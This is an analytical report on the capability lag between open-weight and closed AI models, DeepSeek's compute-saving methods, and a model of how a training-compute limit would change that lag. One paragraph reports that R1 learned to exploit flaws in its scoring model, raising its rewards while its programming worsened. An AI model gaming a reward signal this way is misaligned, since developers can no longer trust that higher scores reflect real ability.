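Outsiders can't test unreleased models, so their comparisons may understate the lag. Epoch AI says that the leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models and that it leaves out any model with too few public benchmark results. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached a given score privately before any public model did. CAISI had access to Mythos Preview, and its results give an idea of the size of the effect. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 19 percentage points and Mythos Preview by 36. A joint project would make this problem worse, because it might not release its best models at all, leaving outsiders nothing to measure a lag against.

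A developer can raise a model's score on a well-known test by training it on similar problems, but this may not improve the model at anything else. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier. CAISI, using tests it had committed to in advance, put it eight months behind.

| Test | Type of task | Are the problems public? | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
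|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | Yes | 91% | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | Yes | 75% | 74% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Yes | 39% | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | No | 42% | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Partly | No score | 46% | 79% |

Open models score nearly as well as closed ones on two famous public tests but far worse on the two that developers can't easily train for. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, yet it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. This fits Epoch's suspicion that open developers aim more of their training at public benchmarks. But keeping test problems secret can't fully explain the gap, because open models also do badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose problems are public.

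Another possibility is that open models are weaker at work that takes many steps. UK AISI's results fit this, with a lag of four months on short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated network. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer exercises, and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep to a plan. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Kimi K3 solves some tasks in a set in which no publicly evaluated model could solve any at the end of 2025. Closed models had first solved some only a few months before Kimi K3 did. Irregular similarly thinks the remaining gap has less to do with security knowledge than with reliability over a long operation. An average over many short tests would hide such a weakness, and long tasks matter most to a business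 that wants to hand over whole jobs.

**Evaluators' effort.** This bias instead makes open models look further behind than they are. Models perform better when evaluators tune their instructions, tools and settings, which evaluators don't always do for open models. UK AISI did no special tuning and thinks it slightly underestimated open models as a result. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without an answer format that Z.ai recommends. Both institutes also switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so a member of the public who wanted help with hacking would get less from those models than the scores suggest.

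These biases probably make the true gap larger than the headline figures. UK AISI says its figure is only a slight underestimate, but the choice of benchmarks alone changed DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated lag by six months. For general capability, a lag of six to eight months behind the best model that exists anywhere is more plausible than two or three, and the lag may be longer for long, unsupervised work.

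### Why the present lag would not carry over to a ban

Open-weight developers are now close behind competitors who sell access to their models, publish some of their methods and lose staff to one another. The open-weight developers can also train models as large as they can afford. A joint project would change most of these conditions.

The most disputed advantage is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It saves the most computation when the original training used a lot of it. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American laboratories now spend more than half their computing on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and learns from the successful attempts. A developer that trains on the finished model's answers gets much of the benefit without having to run the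 failed attempts.

Anthropic claims that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic competes with these firms, and the committee was arguing for measures against them. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

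Nobody appears to have measured how much of the open models' performance comes from distillation, but there are estimates. According to Hindustan Times, researchers put the gap at three to six months, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks it could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the United States so closely.

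ChinaTalk, however, counts distillation as only one part of an advantage it calls "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding behind another. Drafting also includes efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved, cheaper training material, blog posts, gossip and espionage. If all of these together are worth about seven months, distillation alone must be worth less.

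To measure distillation's share properly, someone would have to train the same large model with and without the copied outputs, or see what Chinese firms trained on. In the nearest thing to such an experiment, which was much smaller, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This shows that distillation works well for a small model with a strong teacher, but not how much a large Chinese model gains from Claude or ChatGPT.

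Better evidence of how much distillation matters may come soon. Anthropic says that its new defences have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it doubts that the effect will last. If distillation matters as much as Khan thinks, open models trained after the change should be noticeably further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag does not show this widening, but Moonshot released the model within weeks of Anthropic's account of the defences in October and could have collected its data earlier. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could reach nine months, as China's access to chips also tightens.

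How much outsiders could copy from a joint project would depend on what it sold. Under MacAskill's plan, excluded developers could try to distil the models on sale to countries in good standing. The project might find it easier than Anthropic does to stop them, because Anthropic's defences may cost it 5–7% of its revenue, a loss that a government-backed monopoly could bear more easily than a company with rivals. The project could also keep a model private for months before selling access. ChinaTalk argues that if American laboratories held models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from. MAGIC would also vet its own research, which would cut off another source outsiders could learn from.

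The training limit would also be new. Open developers are already short of computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China, and that China's best models are about six and a half months behind. That shortage can ease as firms raise money or find more chips, but a legal threshold would not rise with their budgets.

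Most of the leading open models now come from Chinese firms with little money and restricted access to chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. The Chinese firms' lag behind closed models therefore reflects these disadvantages as well as any that come from publishing weights. If a rich American laboratory excluded from the joint project published its weights, the best open model could start out much closer to the frontier than Kimi or GLM is now.

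## What do the Llama and DeepSeek releases show about building open models with less compute?

Meta and DeepSeek have both published the weights of their best models, but Meta had far more compute for training. It used more than eleven times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B as DeepSeek used for V3, which came out five months later and scored four points higher on the ECI. The two firms' records show how far skill can make up for a shortage of compute.

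### Llama

Meta changed the design of its models little between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the improvement mainly to better and more varied data and to larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training compute rose 47-fold between Llama 2-70B, released in July 2023, and Llama 3.1 405B, released a year later. Meta's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 113 to 129. Llama 3.1 405B scored slightly higher than the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released sixteen months earlier, and used about 1.8 times as much training compute.

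A few changes did save compute. For example, Meta gave Llama 3 a larger vocabulary of tokens, which raised the average English token from 3.17 characters to 3.94. This cuts the number of tokens in a given text by about a fifth, along with the compute needed to train a model of a given size on it. But Meta didn't use a mixture-of-experts design, so training used all 405 billion parameters for every token.

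Meta switched to mixture of experts for Llama 4, released in April 2025. Both models it published have 17 billion active parameters, according to *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025). The larger one, Maverick, scored only the same as DeepSeek-V3 on the ECI and seven points below DeepSeek-R1, which had been out for over two months. The release was poorly received. LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, complained that Meta had entered a version tuned to please voters rather than the one it had published.

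Epoch estimates that Meta trained Maverick with about two thirds of the compute DeepSeek used for V3. This probably understates the compute behind Maverick, because Meta also trained it on the outputs of Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta never released. In October 2025 the survey described Behemoth as still in training, with a rumoured 288 billion active parameters and about 2 trillion in total. Training a model of that size on the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek later used for V4-Pro would take about 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the compute used for V4-Pro.

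Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. In August, it returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, which it designed to run on a laptop, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that Meta distilled the 30-billion-parameter model from Muse. Glimmer is therefore weak evidence of what a firm could do under a training ban, since such a firm might not be allowed to train the model it would distill from. Meta also promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). In Raschka's December 2026 comparison, however, the best American open model was Amazon's.

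A shortage of compute probably did not cause Meta's decline, since the firm had enough for one of the largest training runs of 2024. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the decline came from poor technical choices and how much from changed priorities. Ample compute did not keep Meta ahead, so an excluded developer that was allowed large training runs could still fall behind.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

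DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. V3.2 followed in December 2025 and V4 in April 2026. The methods that made these models cheap save different resources, and some would help much more than others if training compute were limited.

#### Mixture of experts

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. In most of DeepSeek-V3's layers, many small experts replace the single feed-forward network. The model scores every expert for each token. It runs the eight experts with the highest scores, plus one that handles every token, and adds up the results, giving more weight to the chosen experts with higher scores.

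This can go wrong if most tokens go to the same few experts. The others then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a correction b to each expert's score s and chooses the experts with the highest

s + b

After each training step, the load-balancing method lowers the routing bias b for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few. The bias affects which experts run but not how much weight their results get, so it interferes less with what the model learns.

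This design accounts for nearly all the difference in compute between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, since the two models were trained on similar amounts of text.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked whether DeepSeek's figures for V3 were consistent with the usual formulas for training cost. The formulas predicted 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours. The paper concludes that DeepSeek's training followed the known scaling laws. This makes the reported chip-hours, which some people have doubted, more credible. But the formulas only predict cost, so the check doesn't explain why V3 performs so well for its compute.

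#### Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers

DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which saves time and memory. But 8 bits can represent only a small range of values, so if a developer scales a large group of numbers to fit one extreme value, the small ones lose most of their detail.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two remedies for the imprecision of 8-bit numbers. First, DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, so that an extreme value affected only its own group. Second, it moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products, because it found that its chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next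 token, stayed within 0.25% of its value with 16-bit numbers.

The speed gained from DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic is hard to see in the totals. Meta needed 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), and DeepSeek needed 2.664 million for V3's pre-training. Dividing each model's estimated FLOP by its chip-hours gives almost the same rate, about 340 trillion FLOP per second per chip. The 8-bit arithmetic probably just made up for the time DeepSeek's chips lost exchanging data, which a mixture-of-experts model has to do a lot.

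#### Compressed attention memory

When a model writes a long answer, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them. These numbers can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek-V3 stores a much shorter list of numbers for each token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. This lets a chip serve more users at once, but it saves little arithmetic in pre-training.

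V3.2 also cuts the arithmetic. In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. In V3.2, a small component that needs little compute first scores the earlier tokens. The main model then compares the current token with only the 2,048 highest-scoring ones, which is about one in sixty at the end of a 128,000-token text.

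V4 also merges the stored entries of neighbouring tokens, four at a time in some layers and 128 at a time in others. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory. The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) shrinks the store further by sharing part of it between layers.

These savings matter for training because reasoning models generate thousands of tokens before each answer, and they generate millions of answers during reinforcement learning.

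#### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

DeepSeek built R1 from V3's pre-trained base. It first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, on questions whose answers a program could check. The program compared mathematical results with known answers or ran code against tests, so nobody had to write worked solutions for the model to copy.

R1-Zero attempted each question 16 times. DeepSeek then rated each attempt against the others with the formula

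A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward of the 16 attempts, and s is their standard deviation. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct, then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how well an attempt should do. Using the group's average makes that second model unnecessary.

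R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further training on general tasks. It reports these results in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

| Test | Type of task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
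| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 36.2% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek reported that the whole process took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 had taken. The resulting model nearly doubled V3's score on two of these tests and caught up with OpenAI's best reasoning model from the month before. It improved far less on software engineering, for which DeepSeek had little suitable training data, and on factual recall.

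The method works best where a program can check whether an answer is correct. For writing and general helpfulness, DeepSeek had to use a second model to score R1's answers. DeepSeek found that with too much of this training, R1 learned to exploit flaws in the scoring model, and its rewards rose while its programming got worse. DeepSeek therefore used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning.

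### Which savings would help under a training ban

A firm under a limit counted in FLOP only has to save arithmetic operations, while a firm short of chips also wants to save time and memory.

| Method | What it saves | Value under a FLOP limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic per token | High |
| 8-bit numbers | Time and memory | None if all operations count equally |
| V3's compressed attention memory | Memory when the model runs | Low |
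| V3.2's and V4's selective attention | Arithmetic on long texts | Moderate, mostly in reinforcement learning |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Pre-training that would otherwise be needed for the same skill | High for mathematics and code |

A FLOP limit would also encourage models with more experts. Adding experts without running more of them per token increases the memory and communication a model needs, but hardly changes the amount of arithmetic. DeepSeek has already moved in this direction. V3 used about one in 18 of its parameters for each token, and V4-Pro uses about one in 33. This approach has practical limits, since DeepSeek reports that V4's training repeatedly became unstable and that the company doesn't fully understand why its fixes work.

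### What the "$6 million" paid for

News reports often gave the cost of DeepSeek's breakthrough as $6 million. The number comes from the V3 report, where DeepSeek multiplied its chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
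| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated in the same report that this figure excludes its earlier research and its experiments with designs, methods and data. The figure also excludes salaries and any failed runs before the final one. R1's 147,000 chip-hours would add $294,000, but that excludes preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older chips.

The figure also excludes the cost of buying the hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in under two months. If each H800 cost roughly $31,000, about as much as the H100s in the MIRI draft, the cluster would have cost about $64 million.

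Earlier research, which the cost figure omits, made the final run cheap. DeepSeek had already used its mixture-of-experts design and compressed attention memory in an earlier model, V2, and it tested 8-bit training on two smaller models for about a trillion tokens each. A newcomer with $6 million could not have made V3 in 2024, but it would have an easier time now because DeepSeek published the methods.

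### What less compute cost DeepSeek

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) acknowledges that its model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models, and attributes this to using less training compute. R1's results show the same weakness. It matched o1 in mathematics but was 17 points behind on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts that seldom appear in text. Practice can improve a model's reasoning, but the model can't use reasoning to deduce obscure facts such as a person's date of birth.

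DeepSeek's next models support this explanation. It pre-trained V4-Flash and V4-Pro on nearly the same amount of text and tested them in the same way before post-training:

| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Pre-training compute (FLOP, by 6ND) | At least 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
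| AGIEval (exam questions) | 80.1% | 82.6% | 83.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 87.8% | 88.7% | 90.1% |
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 28.3% | 30.1% | 55.2% |

V4-Flash beat V3.2 on all three tests with at least a quarter less compute, so DeepSeek's methods had clearly improved. But V4-Flash scored only slightly higher than V3.2 on the test of obscure facts. V4-Pro, with almost four times V4-Flash's compute, scored 25 points higher than V4-Flash on that test and less than two points higher on the other two.

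Total size may matter as much as compute here, because V4-Pro also has more than five times as many parameters to store facts in. If so, an excluded developer could recover some of the lost knowledge by adding experts that rarely run. The developer could also let the model search the web, which would help with isolated facts but probably less with problems that depend on broad background knowledge.

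DeepSeek also concedes that V3.2 needs more tokens than the best closed models to match their quality. On problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, the extended-reasoning version of V3.2 did as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro but used an average of 77,000 tokens per problem, compared with Gemini's 22,000. Whoever runs the model pays for those tokens, so users bear part of the cost that DeepSeek saves in training.

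The third weakness it names is complex tasks. DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that closed models seemed to be pulling further ahead on these, partly because open developers used too little compute for post-training. It had raised its own reinforcement learning budget to more than 10% of the cost of pre-training, and results were still improving as the budget grew. This suggests that reinforcement learning took little compute for R1 partly because DeepSeek was just starting to use it. If that share keeps growing, excluded developers will have to use more of their limited compute on reinforcement learning.

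### Are chip export controls a good model for a training ban?

DeepSeek made these models while the United States restricted chip sales to China. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive has said money was never the firm's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Export controls would constrain a firm differently from a training ban, so DeepSeek's record may not show how firms would cope with a training ban.

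Export controls limit the number and quality of chips a firm can get, but not how long it can run them. At the speed DeepSeek achieved in V3's pre-training, its 2,048 chips could have reached 10^25 FLOP in about five and a half months. A legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP would require the firm to stop there, even if it was willing to train for longer.

A chip shortage also slows everything else a firm does, including its experiments and its service to customers. A training ban could be milder in this respect, because an excluded developer that could still buy chips could run far more small experiments than DeepSeek easily could. Firms in countries that MacAskill's treaty left without access to advanced chips would face both the ban and the shortage.

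Chinese firms have also obtained powerful chips despite the controls. Nvidia designed the H800 for China after the first US restrictions, matching the H100's arithmetic speed but with slower links between chips. DeepSeek worked hard to get around the slow links, for example by sending each token to experts on no more than four servers. The United States later banned the H800 too, but Chinese firms kept the ones they had, and they could still rent chips abroad until the rules of November 2026. Smugglers have brought in others. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites V3 as evidence that export controls can't completely stop a country from developing models close to the frontier. That is true of the controls as they were, but DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that the rules had let Nvidia sell, so V3 provides little evidence about what a firm could build under strictly enforced limits.

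The largest difference from a joint project is that companies still sold frontier models under export controls. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that a model could improve greatly by reasoning at length before it answered. It didn't publish the method, but DeepSeek knew that one existed and released R1 four months later. A joint project that kept its best models private could prevent outsiders from learning even that such a method existed.

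DeepSeek is also famous because it succeeded, and plenty of firms with as many chips produced nothing comparable. Its results are therefore a poor guide to how a typical excluded developer would do. This selection effect matters less for the gap between open and closed models, which depends on the best open model, so one DeepSeek among fifty excluded firms could be enough to keep the gap small.

DeepSeek's record is thus most useful for predicting the effect of a ban at about 10^25 FLOP that left chips on sale and some frontier models open to the public. Under those conditions, excluded firms might do better than DeepSeek did, since they could run more experiments. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP and the joint project kept its models and methods secret, excluded firms would probably do much worse.

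## How would a fixed training limit change the gap over time?

A fixed training limit would stop an excluded developer's runs from growing, while the joint project could make its own runs larger every year. Better methods would help both. A simple model can show how these trends combine to make the lag grow or shrink, but its results are not forecasts.

### A model of the lag

Suppose the project's largest training run uses F0 FLOP when the ban begins and grows by a factor g each year, reaching F0 × g^t FLOP after t years. The excluded developer always trains at the threshold, K. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a given amount of training compute yields, rises by a factor a each year for both.

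Multiplying compute by efficiency gives effective compute, the amount a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods of the first day. For the project this is F0 × (ga)^t, and for the excluded developer K × a^t. The model assumes that equal effective compute produces equally capable models. The lag L is then how far back one has to go to find the project at the excluded developer's present level:

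F0 × (ga)^(t − L) = K × a^t

Taking natural logarithms and solving for L gives the lag in years:

L = [ln(F0/K) + t ln g] / ln(ga)

The term ln(F0/K) is the project's head start, and t ln g is what further growth in its compute adds.

For F0, take 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the largest runs at about five times a year, so g = 5. Let a be 3, a common but fairly low estimate, and set the limit K at 10^25 FLOP:

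L = (ln 50 + t ln 5) / ln 15 ≈ 1.4 + 0.6t

The lag starts near 1.4 years and grows by about 0.6 years each year. The excluded developer still improves and reaches the project's starting level after about 3.6 years, when better methods have made up for the fiftyfold difference in compute. By then the project is training with about 300 times its original compute.

Raising or lowering the limit tenfold shifts the lag by about ten months but doesn't change how fast it grows. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the lag would start at 2.3 years. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would cause no lag for about five months, until the project's own runs passed it. The lag would then grow to about a year and a half by three years into the ban, provided that someone outside the project could pay for runs of that size.

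The project might instead hold its compute constant, as MAGIC could while it looked for safe versions of existing systems. For about 3.6 years (ln 50 / ln 3), the lag would grow just as it would if the project's compute kept growing, because the excluded developer would still be working through levels that closed developers had passed before the ban. The lag would then stay at 3.6 years. (This assumes that closed developers' compute had been growing at the same rate until the ban.) The gap in effective compute would differ much sooner. After three years, a project that kept growing would have 6,250 times the excluded developer's effective compute, while one that held its compute constant would have 50 times.

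### How fast does efficiency improve?

The results depend heavily on a, and researchers disagree about it by more than a factor of ten.

The standard estimate of about 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text, and fitted a formula in which each parameter and each token of training data becomes worth more every year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given quality of prediction halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The estimate covers only pre-training and excludes the reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1.

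Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They used three families of Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better methods and data. Their central estimate is a sixfold improvement a year, but the figure is fourfold using Llama 2 and twentyfold using Llama 3.1. They left out models they knew to be distilled.

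This paper allows a check on the lag model. Its central estimate is that capability rises by about 0.3 units a year at fixed training compute, while the frontier has been rising by 0.55. A developer held at fixed compute would therefore advance a little over half as fast as the frontier and fall another 0.46 years behind each year. The lag model gives a similar figure, 0.47, for a = 6.

The fastest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score had fallen since 2023. For each score, he listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The median estimate was that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. His weighted average was 57, which he rounds to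 60.

Some of his lines are absurd, with one implying a 30,000-fold gain in a year. That line starts with Grok 3, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with far less compute. When a critic blamed the high results on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, Scher removed both and still got a median of 16-fold a year and an average of 44-fold. But he also tested reasoning models at their highest effort, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute comes from using more compute when the models run. His best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

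Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and settles on about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The lag model gives these results for a limit of 10^25 FLOP:

| Yearly gain in efficiency (a) | Lag at the start | Growth in the lag each year | Lag after three years | Time to reach the project's starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 years | 0.59 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
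| 6 | 1.2 years | 0.47 years | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 1.0 years | 0.41 years | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 16 | 0.9 years | 0.37 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 60 | 0.7 years | 0.28 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 years |

Faster progress shortens the lag but never stops it from growing, because the project also benefits. Faster progress most affects the time the excluded developer needs to reach the project's starting level, which falls from three and a half years to one.

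### Does the model fit the present?

The model overstates how far behind today's open models are. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, and released it within six months of GPT-5 with an ECI score two points lower. According to the model, making up an elevenfold shortage of compute should take 2.2 years if a is 3, 16 months if a is 6, and seven months even if a is 60. The model also gives a starting lag of 17 months for a 10^25 limit, but the lag today is probably six to eight months, and several of the leading open models are below that limit.

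The compute figures are part of the problem. GPT-5's is speculative, and the largest training run doesn't necessarily produce the best model. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Some laboratories probably get more from their compute than others, since a fivefold gain every month would mean efficiency was rising by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, a year. If F0 is set to GPT-5's compute instead of Grok 4's, the starting lag in the model drops to about eight months, close to the measured lag.

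The model also leaves out computation spent at the time of use, training aimed at popular benchmarks, and distillation, all of which help open developers now. Distillation can save an enormous amount of compute. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capability with only 3% of the teacher's training compute. Compute estimates for a distilled model usually exclude the teacher's training compute, so the saving looks like it came from better methods.

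The assumed growth rate of frontier training compute, fivefold a year, may also be too high. DeepSeek's training compute roughly tripled in the sixteen months between V3 and V4-Pro. Under the model, fivefold annual growth at the frontier would have put DeepSeek about five months further behind over that period. The average lag that Epoch AI found for open models rose by only half a month between its two comparisons. Open developers may have made up the difference by copying, but frontier compute may also have grown more slowly than assumed. Epoch AI notes that AI models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

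A safer estimate therefore starts from the measured lag of half a year and uses the model only to calculate what a limit would add. Adding 0.3 to 0.6 years annually gives a lag of about 1.3 to 2.3 years after three years. This still assumes that the project's compute grows fivefold a year and that both sides benefit equally from better methods.

### Cheaper access to old capabilities, better performance at the frontier

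An excluded developer can fall further behind every year and still make models that would have led the world a few years earlier. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains this with two effects of rising efficiency. Through the access effect, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Through the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance. This also benefits the largest spenders, so they usually reach each new capability first and keep their lead as older capabilities spread.

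Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone's spending stays constant. They then account for the largest developers raising their spending fastest, which widens the gap. A training limit would enforce that difference by law and deny excluded developers part of the performance effect. By efficiency, Pilz and colleagues mean performance per dollar, which includes cheaper chips, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computation per dollar improves by about 1.5 times a year. Under a limit counted in FLOP, cheaper chips would let more firms afford a run at the threshold, but only the project could use the savings to train a larger model.

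How much a widening lag matters depends on the task. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so better models add almost nothing. On tasks with a ceiling like this, excluded developers catch up because the leader's further progress stops mattering. Sorting insurance claims may soon be such a task. In trading and litigation, however, a firm gains by doing better than its opponent, so even a small lead can be worth a great deal. Open-weight models could therefore stay competitive in much routine work while losing the customers who need the best model available.

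### Would both sides share the gains?

The model so far gives both sides the same a. If efficiency instead rises by a factor a_o each year for outsiders and a_p for the project, the lag grows each year by

1 − ln(a_o) / ln(g × a_p)

With g = 5 and a_p = 3, outsiders who managed only a twofold gain each year would fall another 0.74 years behind annually instead of 0.59, and would need 5.6 years to reach the project's starting level. If they managed a 20-fold gain, Scher's best guess for the rate at which later developers catch up, the lag would shrink by about five weeks a year. That could not continue for long, because part of the catch-up rate comes from training on the outputs of better models and from knowing that something can be done, and both become less useful as the gap closes. Both would also become scarce if the project kept its models private.

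Firms already keep some of their gains to themselves. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2 described the model's design, data and training methods, while its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave almost no such details. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that a meaningful part of efficiency gains is proprietary, so methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. It also finds that secret methods contribute only modestly at the frontier, where growth in compute has mattered most. If so, even a project that published everything would pull ahead as long as its compute kept growing.

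A joint project could keep much more to itself than a company does. MAGIC would vet its research and stop its scientists from moving to rival firms. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the project would own its intellectual property and need a two-thirds vote to pass it to private companies.

#### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some methods save more compute the larger the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and the share saved was about the same at every size they tried. The main exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and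 about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

When they extended these trends to the larger models of 2023, the transformer and a better way of dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. For small models, they could find less than a hundredfold improvement between 2012 and 2023, compared with the 22,000-fold that the 2024 study implies.

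This matters for a fixed limit because it suggests that larger training runs account for part of the measured rise in efficiency. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5 times a year. If developers at 10^25 FLOP could expect only that rate, they would need almost ten years to reach the project's starting level.

That is probably too pessimistic. A run of 10^25 FLOP is far larger than anything Gundlach and colleagues tested, so a developer at that limit would already have most of the transformer's benefits. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI doubts that results from such small experiments reveal much about runs a hundred thousand times larger. Epoch AI also thinks better training data explains much of the recent improvement, and a developer doesn't obviously need ever larger runs to benefit from better data.

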